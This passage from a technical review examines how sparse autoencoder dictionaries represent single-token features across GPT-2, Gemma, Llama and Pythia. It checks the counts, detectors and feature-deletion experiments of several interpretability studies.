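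The same ceiling affects a comparison of eight kinds of dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Six of them yield between 150 and 162 features, and Cho and colleagues conclude that the activation function makes little difference there. But these six would have similar counts even if one had many times more single-token features than another. Only the two low results, 63 and 68, clearly differ. A Gemma Scope dictionary with 65,536 features yields 654, one below its ceiling of 655.

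Cho and colleagues state in their abstract that Gemma's selected features are concentrated in layers 0 to 4. In Gemma-2-2B, those five layers hold 26% of the selected features and make up 19% of the model's layers, so the concentration is mild. In Gemma-3-1B, they hold only 12% of the selected features.

A different problem in the late layers is that the detector can select features that predict a word instead of features that are active on it, because it does not use information about what activates a feature. Predictive features are likely near the end of a model, where the residual stream has to determine the next token. Gemma, like GPT-2, uses one table for input and output, so a decoder vector that raises the score of " York" also points towards the embedding of " York", even if the feature is active on " New". This may be why the count in Gemma-2-9B falls to 42 in layers 25 and 26 and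 then rises to 141 in the last layer. Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables, and its count falls to one.

For Llama, Cho and colleagues did check the activations, and all 2,872 selected features were active on their target token at least once in about 524,000 tokens of text. This rules out features that never respond to their target token, but a feature could pass this check and still be active mostly on other tokens.

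### Whether the Gemma percentages can both hold

Cho and colleagues report that single-token features become rarer as models grow, from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% in Gemma-2-9B. The figures for layer 0 alone are 1.35%, 0.50% and 0.01%.

The two figures for Gemma-2-2B can both be right only if 0.47% comes from the activation rules and 0.50% from the alignment detector, because they are inconsistent if both come from the same detector. If 0.47% is the total number of features found divided by the size of one layer, as it is for GPT-2, the total is 77 across all 26 layers, but layer 0 alone has 82. If it is a share of all 425,984 features, the total is about 2,000, but the layer counts add up to 2,626, or 0.62%.

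This is probably what happened. The paper reports a 46-fold difference between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and this number comes out exactly if the activation rules found 23 features in the whole of Gemma-2-9B and one in the whole of Llama:

$$\frac{23 / 16{,}384}{1 / 32{,}768} = 46$$

Twenty-three features are 0.14% of one Gemma layer, which matches the reported figure. An earlier ICLR 2026 version of the paper, *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, covers five models and 3.5 million features and reports the 46-fold difference for layer 0. The later figures are inconsistent with a 46-fold difference at layer 0, because 0.01% of a Gemma layer is only one or two features.

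If the overall percentages all come from the activation rules, the feature count under those rules does fall with model size, from 364 in GPT-2 small to about 77 in Gemma-2-2B and about 23 in Gemma-2-9B. Size may not be the cause, because GPT-2 also differs from the Gemma models in its vocabulary, its training data, how its dictionaries were trained and what layer 0 refers to.

The steeper decline at layer 0 comes from mixing detectors. The alignment detector selects 76 features at layer 0 of Gemma-2-9B, or 0.46%, so the reported 0.01% must come from a different detector. With the alignment detector applied to both Gemma models, the share falls only slightly, from 0.50% to 0.46%.

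### Which words get a feature

Of the 364 features in GPT-2, 138 are for proper nouns, 87 for common verbs, 76 for concrete nouns, 41 for adjectives and 22 for function words such as prepositions. Cho and colleagues also rank tokens by frequency to compare how common the words are at layer 0.

| Frequency rank of the token | Single-token features | Polysemantic features | Share of GPT-2's vocabulary |
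|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 5.7% | 20.4% | 2% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 66.5% | 26.7% | 18% |
| Below 10,000 | 27.8% | 52.9% | 80% |

The paper calls mid-frequency words a "Goldilocks zone" because they are 2.5 times as common among single-token features as among the others. Once vocabulary size is taken into account, as in the last column, very common words are almost as likely to have a counted feature as mid-frequency words, and both are much more likely to have one than rare tokens. If each of the 331 features has its own word, about 19 of the top 1,000 tokens have a feature, or 1.9%, compared with 2.4% of the middle group and 0.2% of the rare group.

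To explain this pattern, Cho and colleagues suggest that rare tokens have to share features, while a model can handle very common words through features that depend on context. The first suggestion is plausible, since Bloom's layer 0 has fewer active features than GPT-2 has tokens. The second can't be true of layer 0, where no feature can depend on context. The complete-word rule may also contribute to the pattern, because it removes word fragments, which are unlikely to be spread evenly across frequency ranks.

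Cho and colleagues also looked for the GPT-2 features in Gemma by comparing labels, which they converted to vectors with a sentence-embedding model. They found a Gemma counterpart for 87 of the 364 GPT-2 features (24%). Names had counterparts most often (33%) and function words least often (14%). The true overlap could be higher, because two labels for the same feature can differ substantially, as the example of " follows" shows.

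### Decoder vectors close to the embeddings

The decoder vectors offer a check that doesn't use activations. For single-token features in GPT-2's layer 0, Cho and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.103 between pairs of decoder vectors, against 0.022 for polysemantic features. Their figure of 4.7 times tighter is the ratio of the two. The difference is small in absolute terms, because the cosines correspond to angles of about 84 and 89 degrees, so even the single-token vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another.

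Part of the clustering probably comes from the complete-word rule. Without that rule, the ratio drops from 4.7 to 3.4 at the same gap and purity thresholds. All the counted tokens begin with a space, and two-thirds of them are in the same frequency band. If token embeddings reflect either property, the features' decoder vectors will share a similarity unrelated to being single-token features.

The paper also estimates that the vectors for single-token features effectively span about 60 dimensions, and those for the other features about 118. This result is less stable, because the ratio between the two estimates rises from about 2 at the main thresholds to 15 without the complete-word rule and 18 at the strictest setting.

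The third measurement is the cosine between each feature's decoder vector and the embedding of the token that most activates the feature. It averages 0.67 for single-token features and 0.39 for polysemantic ones. A high value is expected at GPT-2's layer 0, because the dictionary reconstructs the token embedding plus a position vector. The polysemantic average is more surprising. It is also a strong alignment, since two random vectors in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Some of it may come from a component that all GPT-2 embeddings share, but many of the features classed as polysemantic probably also track mainly one token.

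Cho and colleagues describe single-token features as a bridge between input and output because 89% of them also raise their own token's output score more than any other token's, compared with 12% of polysemantic features. In GPT-2 this isn't independent evidence, because the model uses the same embedding table for input and output.

### The break between the first two dictionaries

GPT-2's count falls from 331 at layer 0 to 17 at layer 1. Cho and colleagues link this drop to an abrupt change in the dictionaries, which they measure in two ways.

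One method is to look for each feature's closest match in the next layer. In GPT-2, 86.8% of layer 0 features have no match in layer 1 with a cosine similarity above 0.3, while only 16% of layer 1 features have no such match in layer 2. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures are 82.8% and 51.9%, and the share of unmatched features falls below 5% in later layers.

The other measure, Grassmannian alignment, compares whole dictionaries. For each layer, it takes the 50 directions along which the decoder vectors vary most. These directions span a subspace, and the measure is the average cosine of the 50 angles $\theta_i$ between the subspaces of neighbouring layers:

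$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} \cos\theta_i$$

The score equals 1 when the subspaces are identical. Two random subspaces would score about 0.22 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304.

| Step | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Layer 2 to 3 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Layer 3 to 4 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
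| Layer 4 to 5 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Later steps, average | 0.92 | 0.51 |

In GPT-2, the main directions of layers 0 and 1 are therefore almost unrelated, and from layer 1 onwards they hardly change. Gemma-2-2B has no such abrupt change. Its first step has the lowest score, but that score is still well above chance, and the scores for the next four steps are not much higher.

The first step also crosses block 0 in GPT-2 but block 1 in Gemma. Cho and colleagues attribute both breaks to layer 0 encoding token identity before attention moves information between positions. That could be right for GPT-2, but Gemma's layer 0 already includes one round of attention.

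Even in GPT-2, directions can change while the content stays the same. The first block could rewrite information about the current token in new directions, and a dictionary trained on the result would have different decoder vectors for the same words. Several observations suggest that this is a large part of what happens.

Single-token features change less between layers 0 and 1 than other features do. Cho and colleagues compare the cosine similarity of matched features in the two layers with that of random pairs. On average, single-token features are 10.7 standard deviations above chance, and polysemantic features are 4.0 above. If the random pairs behave like random directions in 768 dimensions, these averages correspond to cosines of roughly 0.39 and 0.14.

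GPT-2 still has features for "follow" in later layers. One at layer 1 on Neuronpedia raises the score of "follow" by 1.09 and of " follow" by 1.04, and raises " follows" and " Follow" by nearly as much. A similar feature at layer 2, which Neuronpedia labels as instances of the word "follow", raises the first two by 0.91 and 0.85. These later features seem to raise the forms of the word almost equally, whereas the layer 0 feature for " follows" raises its own token about twice as much as any other form. The later features still fit the definition of a single-token feature, which allows inflected variants, but the gap rule would probably reject them because it requires one form to be well above the others. These are output scores, not activations, so they only suggest what the rule would decide.

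The paper's own examples are the clearest evidence of an undercount. Cho and colleagues inspected the most persistent feature pairs between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 to check whether matched features keep their meaning. Most were single-token features for names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". These three examples already exceed the paper's layer counts, which list only two single-token features in each of the two layers.

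A one-word label on a later feature doesn't always mean that the count missed a single-token feature. Neuronpedia labels one feature at layer 9, where the count is zero, as occurrences of the word "Manhattan". Its firing density is 0.051%, compared with 0.011% for the "Manhattan" feature that Cho and colleagues list at layer 0. If the layer 0 feature is active wherever the word occurs, the layer 9 feature must also be active on many other tokens.

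### How much of layer 0 is single-token

Under the strict rules, single-token features are a small minority in every layer of all six models. The highest share is at GPT-2's layer 0, where they make up 331 features, or 1.35% of the dictionary and about 1.7% of the features that are ever active. They make up an even smaller share of activations. The eight examples in the paper have an average firing density of about 0.016%, and if the other counted features are similar, only about one token in 20 activates any of the 331. About 12 features in Bloom's dictionary are active on each token.

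Including word fragments, which are also single vocabulary items, raises the count substantially, to 4,227 features. Cho and colleagues don't say how these features are distributed across layers. If 91% of them are in layer 0, as with the strict count, they make up about 16% of that layer. The paper's loosest setting gives 12,847 features, which could make up about half of layer 0, but only if nearly all of them are there. At that setting, fewer than half of the labels contain the feature's top token.

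Other work on the same dictionaries supports the looser view. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) found that many features in Bloom's set mostly track simple statistics of the input. According to a post of the same title about the same method, features that are active almost only on one token make up a significant portion of public dictionaries.

Cho and colleagues do not report a loose count for any layer of Gemma or Llama, so it is still an open question whether single tokens dominate the first layers of those models.

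## The same model under different dictionaries

The 46-fold gap between Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B is the largest difference between model families in the single-token counts. The two models differ in vocabulary, training text and depth, and their dictionaries were trained with different recipes, so this comparison can't show whether the gap comes from the models or the dictionaries. Changing the detector or the dictionary while keeping the model the same is more informative.

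### Where the 46-fold gap goes

The gap appears under the activation rules, and Cho and colleagues attribute it to He, Shu and colleagues' conversion of the Llama dictionaries from TopK to a threshold. Under TopK, only the K strongest features on each token are active. A feature with strength 4 might make the top 50 on one token but miss it on another where many features are stronger. With a threshold of 3, it is active on both.

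This conversion changes where a feature is weakly active, but the gap rule compares only the feature's two highest values, and a threshold leaves every value above it unchanged. If the two highest values are 10 and 6, a threshold of 3 keeps both and the gap stays at 0.40. The conversion could narrow the gap only by adding a strong value that TopK had excluded, which should be rare. Cho and colleagues report gaps of at most 0.17 in Llama Scope, below the 0.3 the rule requires, and up to 0.76 in Gemma Scope. Something other than the conversion probably keeps the two highest values close together in Llama Scope. For example, its features may respond almost equally to several forms of a word.

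The detector based on decoder vectors gives a very different picture:

| | Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 2,872 (0.27%) | 3,759 (0.55%) |
| Layer 0 | 280 (0.85%) | 76 (0.46%) |
| Layers 0 to 5 | 1,733 (0.88%) | 755 (0.77%) |
| Layer 6 onwards | 1,139 (0.13%) | 3,004 (0.51%) |

The gap shrinks to a factor of two, and all of the remaining gap comes from layer 6 onwards. In the first six layers, Llama has the slightly higher share. Some of the difference in later layers may come from Gemma's shared input and output table, which lets the detector pick up features that predict a word. These figures remove the evidence for a 46-fold difference, but they don't show that the two models are alike, because the detector's 1% limit hides how many features either model has.

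### Two sets of dictionaries for the same Gemma models

Cho and colleagues also applied this detector to community-made BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B. The shares in the first layers are:

| Layer | Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.79% | 0.54% | 0.72% |
| 1 | 0.95% | 0.20% | 0.36% | 0.27% |
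| 2 | 0.96% | 0.50% | 0.34% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.91% | 0.57% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| 4 | 0.86% | 0.64% | 0.67% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 0.82% | 0.91% | 0.87% | 0.08% |

Between layers 0 and 1 of Gemma-2-2B, the share nearly doubles in one set of dictionaries and falls by three-quarters in the other. In Gemma-3-1B, the share falls after layer 0 in both sets, but by layer 5 the two shares differ more than tenfold. Changing only the dictionaries can therefore reverse a trend over the first few layers. The BatchTopK dictionaries are also twice as wide as the others (32,768 features), so the activation rule isn't necessarily the cause.

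The two sets also tend to pick out different words. In layers 0 to 24 of Gemma-2-2B, the detector selected 2,525 Gemma Scope features, but Cho and colleagues found only 473 cases where both dictionaries had a selected feature for the same token at the same layer. The true overlap is probably larger, because a feature can exist in both dictionaries but fall within the top 1% of gaps in only one.

At layer 12 of the same model, six kinds of dictionary have nearly identical counts, mostly because of the detector's limit. The comparison is otherwise good, because all six share the same model, layer and width. Using a fixed cosine threshold instead of the percentile would let the counts differ.

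### Deleting a feature and measuring the damage

Two dictionaries could have equally many single-token features and still differ in how much the model depends on the directions they describe. Cho and colleagues tested this by deleting features one at a time:

1. They run the model on 4,096 passages of 128 tokens and find every position where the feature is active.
2. At each position they subtract the feature's contribution, its strength $f_i$ times its decoder vector $d_i$, from the activation vector $a$. The rest of the vector stays as it was, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.
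3. They run the remaining layers on the changed vector and record the logit, or output score, of the feature's target token $t$.
4. They repeat the measurement with control features from the same dictionary that are not single-token features and have a similar average strength.
5. For each layer, a statistical test checks whether the single-token features lower the logit more than the controls do.

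In symbols, the damage is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = z_t(a - f_i d_i) - z_t(a)$$

averaged over the feature's active positions. A fall of 1 means that the target token becomes about 2.7 times less likely relative to a token whose score hasn't changed.

At each position, the model predicts the next token, so the test for a " follow" feature measures the probability the model assigns to a second " follow" immediately after the first. This shows whether information about the word reaches the output, but not whether the model depends on the feature to process the sentence.

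The damage was significant in 178 of 208 layers after correcting for the number of tests. In Gemma, part of this result follows from how the detector works. Because Gemma's input and output tables are the same, subtracting a vector that points towards a token's embedding lowers that token's score unless later layers compensate. Random controls are seldom related to the target token, so they are a weak comparison.

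Cho and colleagues therefore added controls whose decoder vectors also point towards the target. In five Gemma-2-2B layers, 315 controls had almost the same cosine similarity to the target embedding as the single-token features. Their median effect was close to zero (+0.00004), compared with −0.0032 for single-token features, so alignment alone doesn't explain the result in those layers. Llama had no controls that matched this closely. At its layer 1, the closest controls lowered the logit by 1.32 on average, compared with 1.91 for the single-token features. Much of the drop in that layer may come from removing any feature that points roughly towards the token.

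At layer 0 of Llama, deleting a feature significantly lowers the logit, but only by 0.006 on average. In Gemma-3-1B, neither set of dictionaries shows significant damage in layers 0 to 3. Because the two sets agree, this result is more likely than most here to be a property of the model.

### Early and late deletions

In Gemma-2-2B, deletions in the last quarter of the model change the output most. The average damage grows from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last with Gemma Scope, and from 0.006 to 0.182 with BatchTopK. Gemma-2-9B follows the same trend overall, except in its first two layers, where the damage is 0.18 and 0.23. Damage then stays below 0.05 until layer 17.

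Llama is an exception to the rule. Its damage peaks at 1.83 in layer 1, is still between 0.8 and 1.0 in layers 13 to 18, and falls to 0.11 by layer 30.

Deleting features in early layers disturbs later layers most. Cho and colleagues measure this with the logit lens, which applies the model's output table to an intermediate activation vector as if it were the final one. A layer "anchors" a later layer if deleting its features significantly changes the logit-lens result for the target token at the later layer. In the two smaller Gemma models, total disturbance is 4 to 16 times greater for deletions in the first quarter of the layers than in the last quarter.

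But an early layer also has more layers after it. In a 26-layer model, the first six layers have on average about 22 layers after them, and the last six have two or three. If the total adds up the disturbance in every later layer, as its name suggests, equal disturbance per layer would produce a ratio of about nine. Only BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, with a ratio of 16, clearly exceeds that.

### Recovery under each family

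Recovery measures how far the target token drops in the logit lens ranking at the layer of the deletion. A feature counts as recovered if the token's average rank after deletion is no more than twice its earlier rank. For example, a feature is recovered if its token drops from 40th to 70th place, but not if it drops to 100th.

| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with significant damage | Layers that anchor a later one | Features recovered |
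|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

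Cho and colleagues conclude that Llama Scope features are redundant, meaning that other features make up for a deleted one. But a high "recovery" figure only means that the token's rank hardly changed. No part of the model runs between the deletion and the measurement, so the model has no chance to recover.

The models themselves could explain this. The detector selects features using the input table, while the logit lens uses the output table. These tables are separate in Llama, so subtracting a selected direction may not change the logit lens result much. The effect on the final output is also evidence against redundancy. Deleting a typical single-token feature lowers the target's logit by 0.37 in Llama-3.1-8B, but by at most 0.027 in any Gemma condition. Anchoring also relies on the logit lens, so the low Llama counts in that column have the same problem.

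Only Llama models have Llama Scope dictionaries in this experiment, so the table can't separate the effect of these dictionaries from that of the model. But in Gemma-3-1B, recovery is 90.8% with Gemma Scope and 68.4% with BatchTopK, a difference that must come from the dictionaries. (The Gemma-3-1B dictionaries presumably belong to Gemma Scope 2.) In Gemma-2-2B, recovery differs by less than three percentage points between the two sets.

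### Matched tokens give opposite answers

Averages over a whole layer can differ just because the dictionaries have features for different words. Cho and colleagues therefore compared Gemma Scope and BatchTopK on 627 pairs of features matched by model, layer and target token. Deleting the BatchTopK feature moved the target down 278 places in the output ranking on average, against 196 for Gemma Scope. In layers 0 to 18 the difference was larger, with average drops of 324 and 112 places. Recovery was almost the same, at 67.5% and 65.6%.

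Agreement also depended on the type of token. In Gemma-2-2B, the two dictionaries' counts of anchored layers differed by at most two in 93% of pairs for code and mathematics tokens, but in only 29% for function words. The pairs cover just 157 different tokens, many of which recur at several layers, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent pairs would be.

A second comparison used 142 matched tokens at layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, with TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of the same width and similar design. This time JumpReLU features did more damage, at 311 places against 200 for TopK. Cho and colleagues infer that the activation rule alone can't explain the difference between families, which leaves the rest of the training recipe as a possible explanation.

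Their own sparsity tests complicate this. Deleting a TopK feature lowers the logit by an average of 0.152 at $k=25$, but by only 0.036 at $k=100$. For JumpReLU features, the drop stays near 0.04 at every L0 from 14 to 95. At an L0 of about 25, deleting a TopK feature therefore lowers the logit nearly four times as much as deleting a JumpReLU feature, although deleting the JumpReLU feature lowers the token's rank more. The two measures can disagree because a token far down the ranking can lose hundreds of places when its logit falls only slightly.

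The rest of the training recipe does seem to matter. Subtracting Gemma Scope features at this layer does less damage than subtracting features from the other JumpReLU dictionary. Cho and colleagues suggest that this is because Gemma Scope fixes its decoder vectors at length one. Length alone can't be the reason, since the amount subtracted is the feature's strength times its decoder vector, and doubling the vector while halving the strength leaves that product unchanged. But training under that constraint may still produce different features.

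### The same recipe with another random seed

Two SAEs trained the same way on the same model can still learn partly different dictionaries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors. SAEs trained on a middle MLP of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The overlap was lower in the earlier layers and the last layer than in the middle ones.

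Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual features. They call a feature stable if at least 95% of other runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do. These are their results for TopK dictionaries with 16,384 features:

| Model | Layer | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 21.9% | 33.9% |
| | 7 | 8.0% | 44.7% |
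| | 10 | 3.1% | 48.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 42.1% |
| | 7 | 6.2% | 51.3% |
| | 10 | 6.4% | 46.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 65.3% |
| | 12 | 1.3% | 56.3% |
| | 18 | 0.5% | 68.1% |

In a separate run with 21 dictionaries for each layer of GPT-2, stable features were more common in deeper layers and unstable ones were rarer. A single dictionary is therefore a less reliable list of GPT-2's features in the early layers than in later ones.

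The unstable features at layer 7 of GPT-2 are mostly the kind that researchers expect to find early in a model. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% for stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4.1% of labels for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "wr". Features for whole words are more often stable, so a count of word-fragment features may vary more between runs than a count of whole-word features.

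The share of each feature type could still be similar across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspace, though their individual directions differ. Two dictionaries might then split the same spelling information into different fragments but contain similar numbers of fragment features. This is a guess, because neither study counts feature types separately for each seed.

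Sparsity and the activation rule also affect stability. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK dictionaries at layer 3 of Pythia-70M with three seeds. At $k=64$, 64% of features had a match in both other runs, but at $k=256$ only 3.4% did. Gerasimov and colleagues compared activation rules at layer 7 of GPT-2, with L0 at about 60, and found that 81% of features were stable with ReLU and an L1 penalty, 62% with JumpReLU and 52% with TopK. But the ReLU dictionaries reconstruct the activations less well. If the same order holds in the first layers, Bloom's GPT-2 features are more reproducible than those of a TopK suite.

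Ranking features by how much damage their deletion does can make the problem worse. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at layer 3 of Pythia-1.4B, only 14% of the 50 most damaging features had a match in another run. Removing the direction of the very large activations before training raised the figure to 68%.

Sharing a seed can also make dictionaries look more alike than they should. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every Gemma Scope dictionary started from the same seed. Some of the continuity between Gemma-2-2B's later layers may therefore come from shared starting weights rather than the model.

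### What a wider dictionary adds

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the effect of dictionary width by moving features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Features that improved the reconstruction carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while those that worsened it carried much of the same information the smaller dictionary already contained. Features whose decoder vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction.

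Of 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of them was an n-gram feature for "make sure". Doubling the dictionary size can therefore add features for whole phrases, which a count of the smaller dictionary's features would miss.

Wider dictionaries also combine properties. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It split the "Einstein" feature into parts that included science, famous people and words starting with a capital E. The first letter, a token-category property, had become part of a more specific feature. Someone counting features by type would record the Einstein feature but miss this property.

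All their GPT-2 dictionaries come from layer 8, and results from Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the first layers behave differently. At the earliest layer tested in each of their three models, wider dictionaries had a smaller share of unstable features. In GPT-2's layer 4, that share fell from 21.9% to 8.8% as the width quadrupled. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite in a middle MLP of Pythia-160M, where wider dictionaries shared fewer features. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports close agreement between widths at layer 1, with an average best-match cosine of 0.94, but its model was trained on molecules rather than ordinary text.

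### What a fair comparison would hold constant

To compare model families fairly, researchers would have to train new dictionaries with the same activation rule, L0, training text, number of training tokens and treatment of very large activations. They would also have to use the same site in each model, which rules out comparing Bloom's layer 0 with anyone else's. One block is a larger part of a small model, so results should cover several early layers.

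Width is harder to match because the models' vocabularies have very different sizes, so their dictionaries can't have both the same width and the same number of features per vocabulary item. In the dictionaries compared here, GPT-2 has about one feature for every two vocabulary items, Llama one for every four and Gemma-2 one for every sixteen. Training dictionaries of several widths for each model would show whether width changes the result.

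The detector should measure activations on the same text in every model, with no fixed limit on how many features it can count, and it should work the same way whether or not a model's input and output share an embedding table. Using several seeds per model would then show how much a share varies by chance.

Gerasimov and colleagues have already done much of the training, using one TopK recipe with three widths and many seeds on GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They measured whether features reappear but did not classify them by type, and outside GPT-2 they began at layer 4 or later. Extending those runs to the first blocks and counting the feature types in each would most directly test whether the models differ.

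## Common words and short phrases in GPT-2 small and Pythia

Features for whole words reappear across training runs more reliably than features for word fragments. Dooms and Wilhelm offer a reason why dictionaries contain so many whole-word features. The last few tokens largely determine an activation vector, and some tokens and phrases appear far more often than others in the training text, so an SAE lowers its error most by learning the common ones.

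### Why training rewards features for frequent tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm tested how much the last few tokens matter by running models on a full passage and then on only its last token, preceded by a start-of-text marker. They compared the two activation vectors at the same layer and found high cosine similarities in every model and layer. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were usually enough to approximate the vector from the full passage.

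A second comparison is more informative, because high cosines could come partly from a component that all activations share. At least a fifth of the time, the vector for the full passage was closer to the vector for its own last token, or a near-identical spelling, than to that of any other token. This was true even in Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Each token's vector is what the model computes at that layer when given the token alone, so a vector at layer 8 can pass this test even if it no longer resembles the token's embedding.

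Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that in OpenWebText, the corpus Bloom used for GPT-2, about 2,000 short sequences may appear more than a million times as often as an arbitrary one.

Suppose, for example, that every activation vector has a squared length of 100 and a cosine of 0.9 with the vector for its last token. The token's direction then accounts for 0.9² × 100 = 81 of the 100, which leaves 19 for everything else in the text. If a token makes up one in 1,000 tokens, a feature for it removes 81 units of squared error each time the token appears, or 81,000 units per million tokens. A topic feature that removes 10 of the remaining 19 units on one token in 10,000 removes only 1,000 units per million tokens. To remove as much error as the token feature, it would have to apply to about one token in 123. An L1 penalty widens the gap, because the penalty grows with a feature's strength while the error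 removed grows with the square of that strength.

However, Dooms and Wilhelm point out that vectors computed from only the last few tokens are close in squared error but lead to worse predictions. The remaining 19 units may therefore contain much of what later layers need.

In layers 5, 8 and 11 of Bloom's set, the reconstruction error for single tokens falls as the tokens become more common, as the argument predicts. The effect is weaker for pairs of tokens. The argument also implies that a token's chance of having a feature should level off among common tokens, because one feature per token is enough. The strict counts by Cho and colleagues do level off among the 10,000 most frequent tokens, and their statistical test rejects an allocation proportional to frequency.

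### What the layer 8 features respond to

Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35 to 45% of the features in Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries reconstruct common single tokens and almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. These percentages add up to more than 100%, so the two groups overlap. A feature for " the" is also active on " of the", so the 70% is not a strict count of n-gram features.

They tested the idea at Bloom's layer 8, the residual stream after eight of GPT-2's twelve blocks. They gave the model single tokens, recorded which features became active, and used the results to predict which tokens would activate each feature in ordinary text. At least one single token activated 76% of the features. For 39% of these, the prediction from the strongest token was right, and for 66% at least one predicted token was right. These are about 30% and 50% of the whole layer, on either side of the 35 to 45%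 estimate. The other 24% responded to no single token. Some features also responded to none of 212,000 common sequences of up to six tokens, and these had more interesting meanings.

Dooms and Wilhelm also classified the first 21 features of this dictionary by hand:

| Type | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One word or word piece | 9 | "told", "recipe"/"recipes", "Ste" |
| A group of single tokens | 4 | numbers; weeks/months/years |
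| A group of token pairs | 3 | the token after "sorry"; "s" after a number |
| Tokens or pairs plus information from attention | 2 | causal phrases such as "due to" |
| Information from attention | 2 | separators in times |
| Unclear | 1 | |

Nine of 21 is 43%, although the margin of error is wide for so small a sample. Cho and colleagues found only one single-token feature in this entire layer under their strict rules, perhaps because features such as the "recipe" one respond almost equally to several forms of a word.

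Dictionary size affects how many tokens a feature represents. Bloom also published a series of layer 8 dictionaries of different sizes, and Dooms and Wilhelm counted how many single tokens strongly activate each feature. The smallest dictionaries are too small to include features for one token or a small set of tokens. Medium-sized ones have features for several tokens each, and the largest have features for specific tokens. This fits with the context-specific " P" features in Bricken and colleagues' larger dictionary if features for groups of tokens first split into features for single tokens, which then split by context.

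Most of these measurements come from layers 5 to 11. They show that token features persist deep into GPT-2 small, but not how common they are in the first layers. The argument should apply even more strongly there, because attention has had less opportunity to add context, and none at Bloom's layer 0.

More recent work also finds features outside the first layers that depend on a few tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measures how much of a feature's total activation falls on its top 30 tokens. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, between 30% and 78% of the top-ranked candidates for "reasoning" features have more than half their activation on those 30 tokens. These percentages are not shares of single-token features, because 30 tokens can form a broad category and the ranking may favour features for words common in reasoning text.

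### A lookup table for tokens

If frequent tokens crowd out other features, supplying the token information separately should change what a dictionary learns. Dooms and Wilhelm did this by adding a table with one vector for each vocabulary item:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(t)$$

Here $t$ is the current token. The encoder works as before, but the features now only have to reconstruct what the table leaves out. Each entry in the table starts as half the vector that the model computes for the token alone, and training then adjusts it.

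At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these "tokenized" SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active features. With 30 active features per token, the table improved reconstruction at every layer from 5 to 11. The tokenized SAEs also reached the ordinary SAEs' final quality 6 to 10 times faster during training.

The table also helped in Pythia-1.4B. The figures below show how much the model's loss rises when the reconstruction, with 50 active features per token, replaces the original activations.

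| Layer of Pythia-1.4B | TopK | TopK with lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% |

The improvement stays at about three percentage points from layer 12 to layer 20. These dictionaries were trained on only 70 million tokens, but Dooms and Wilhelm saw no sign that the ordinary ones were catching up. The main drawback was more dead features, which are never active. They made up 10 to 50% of the tokenized dictionaries for layers 5 to 10 of GPT-2.

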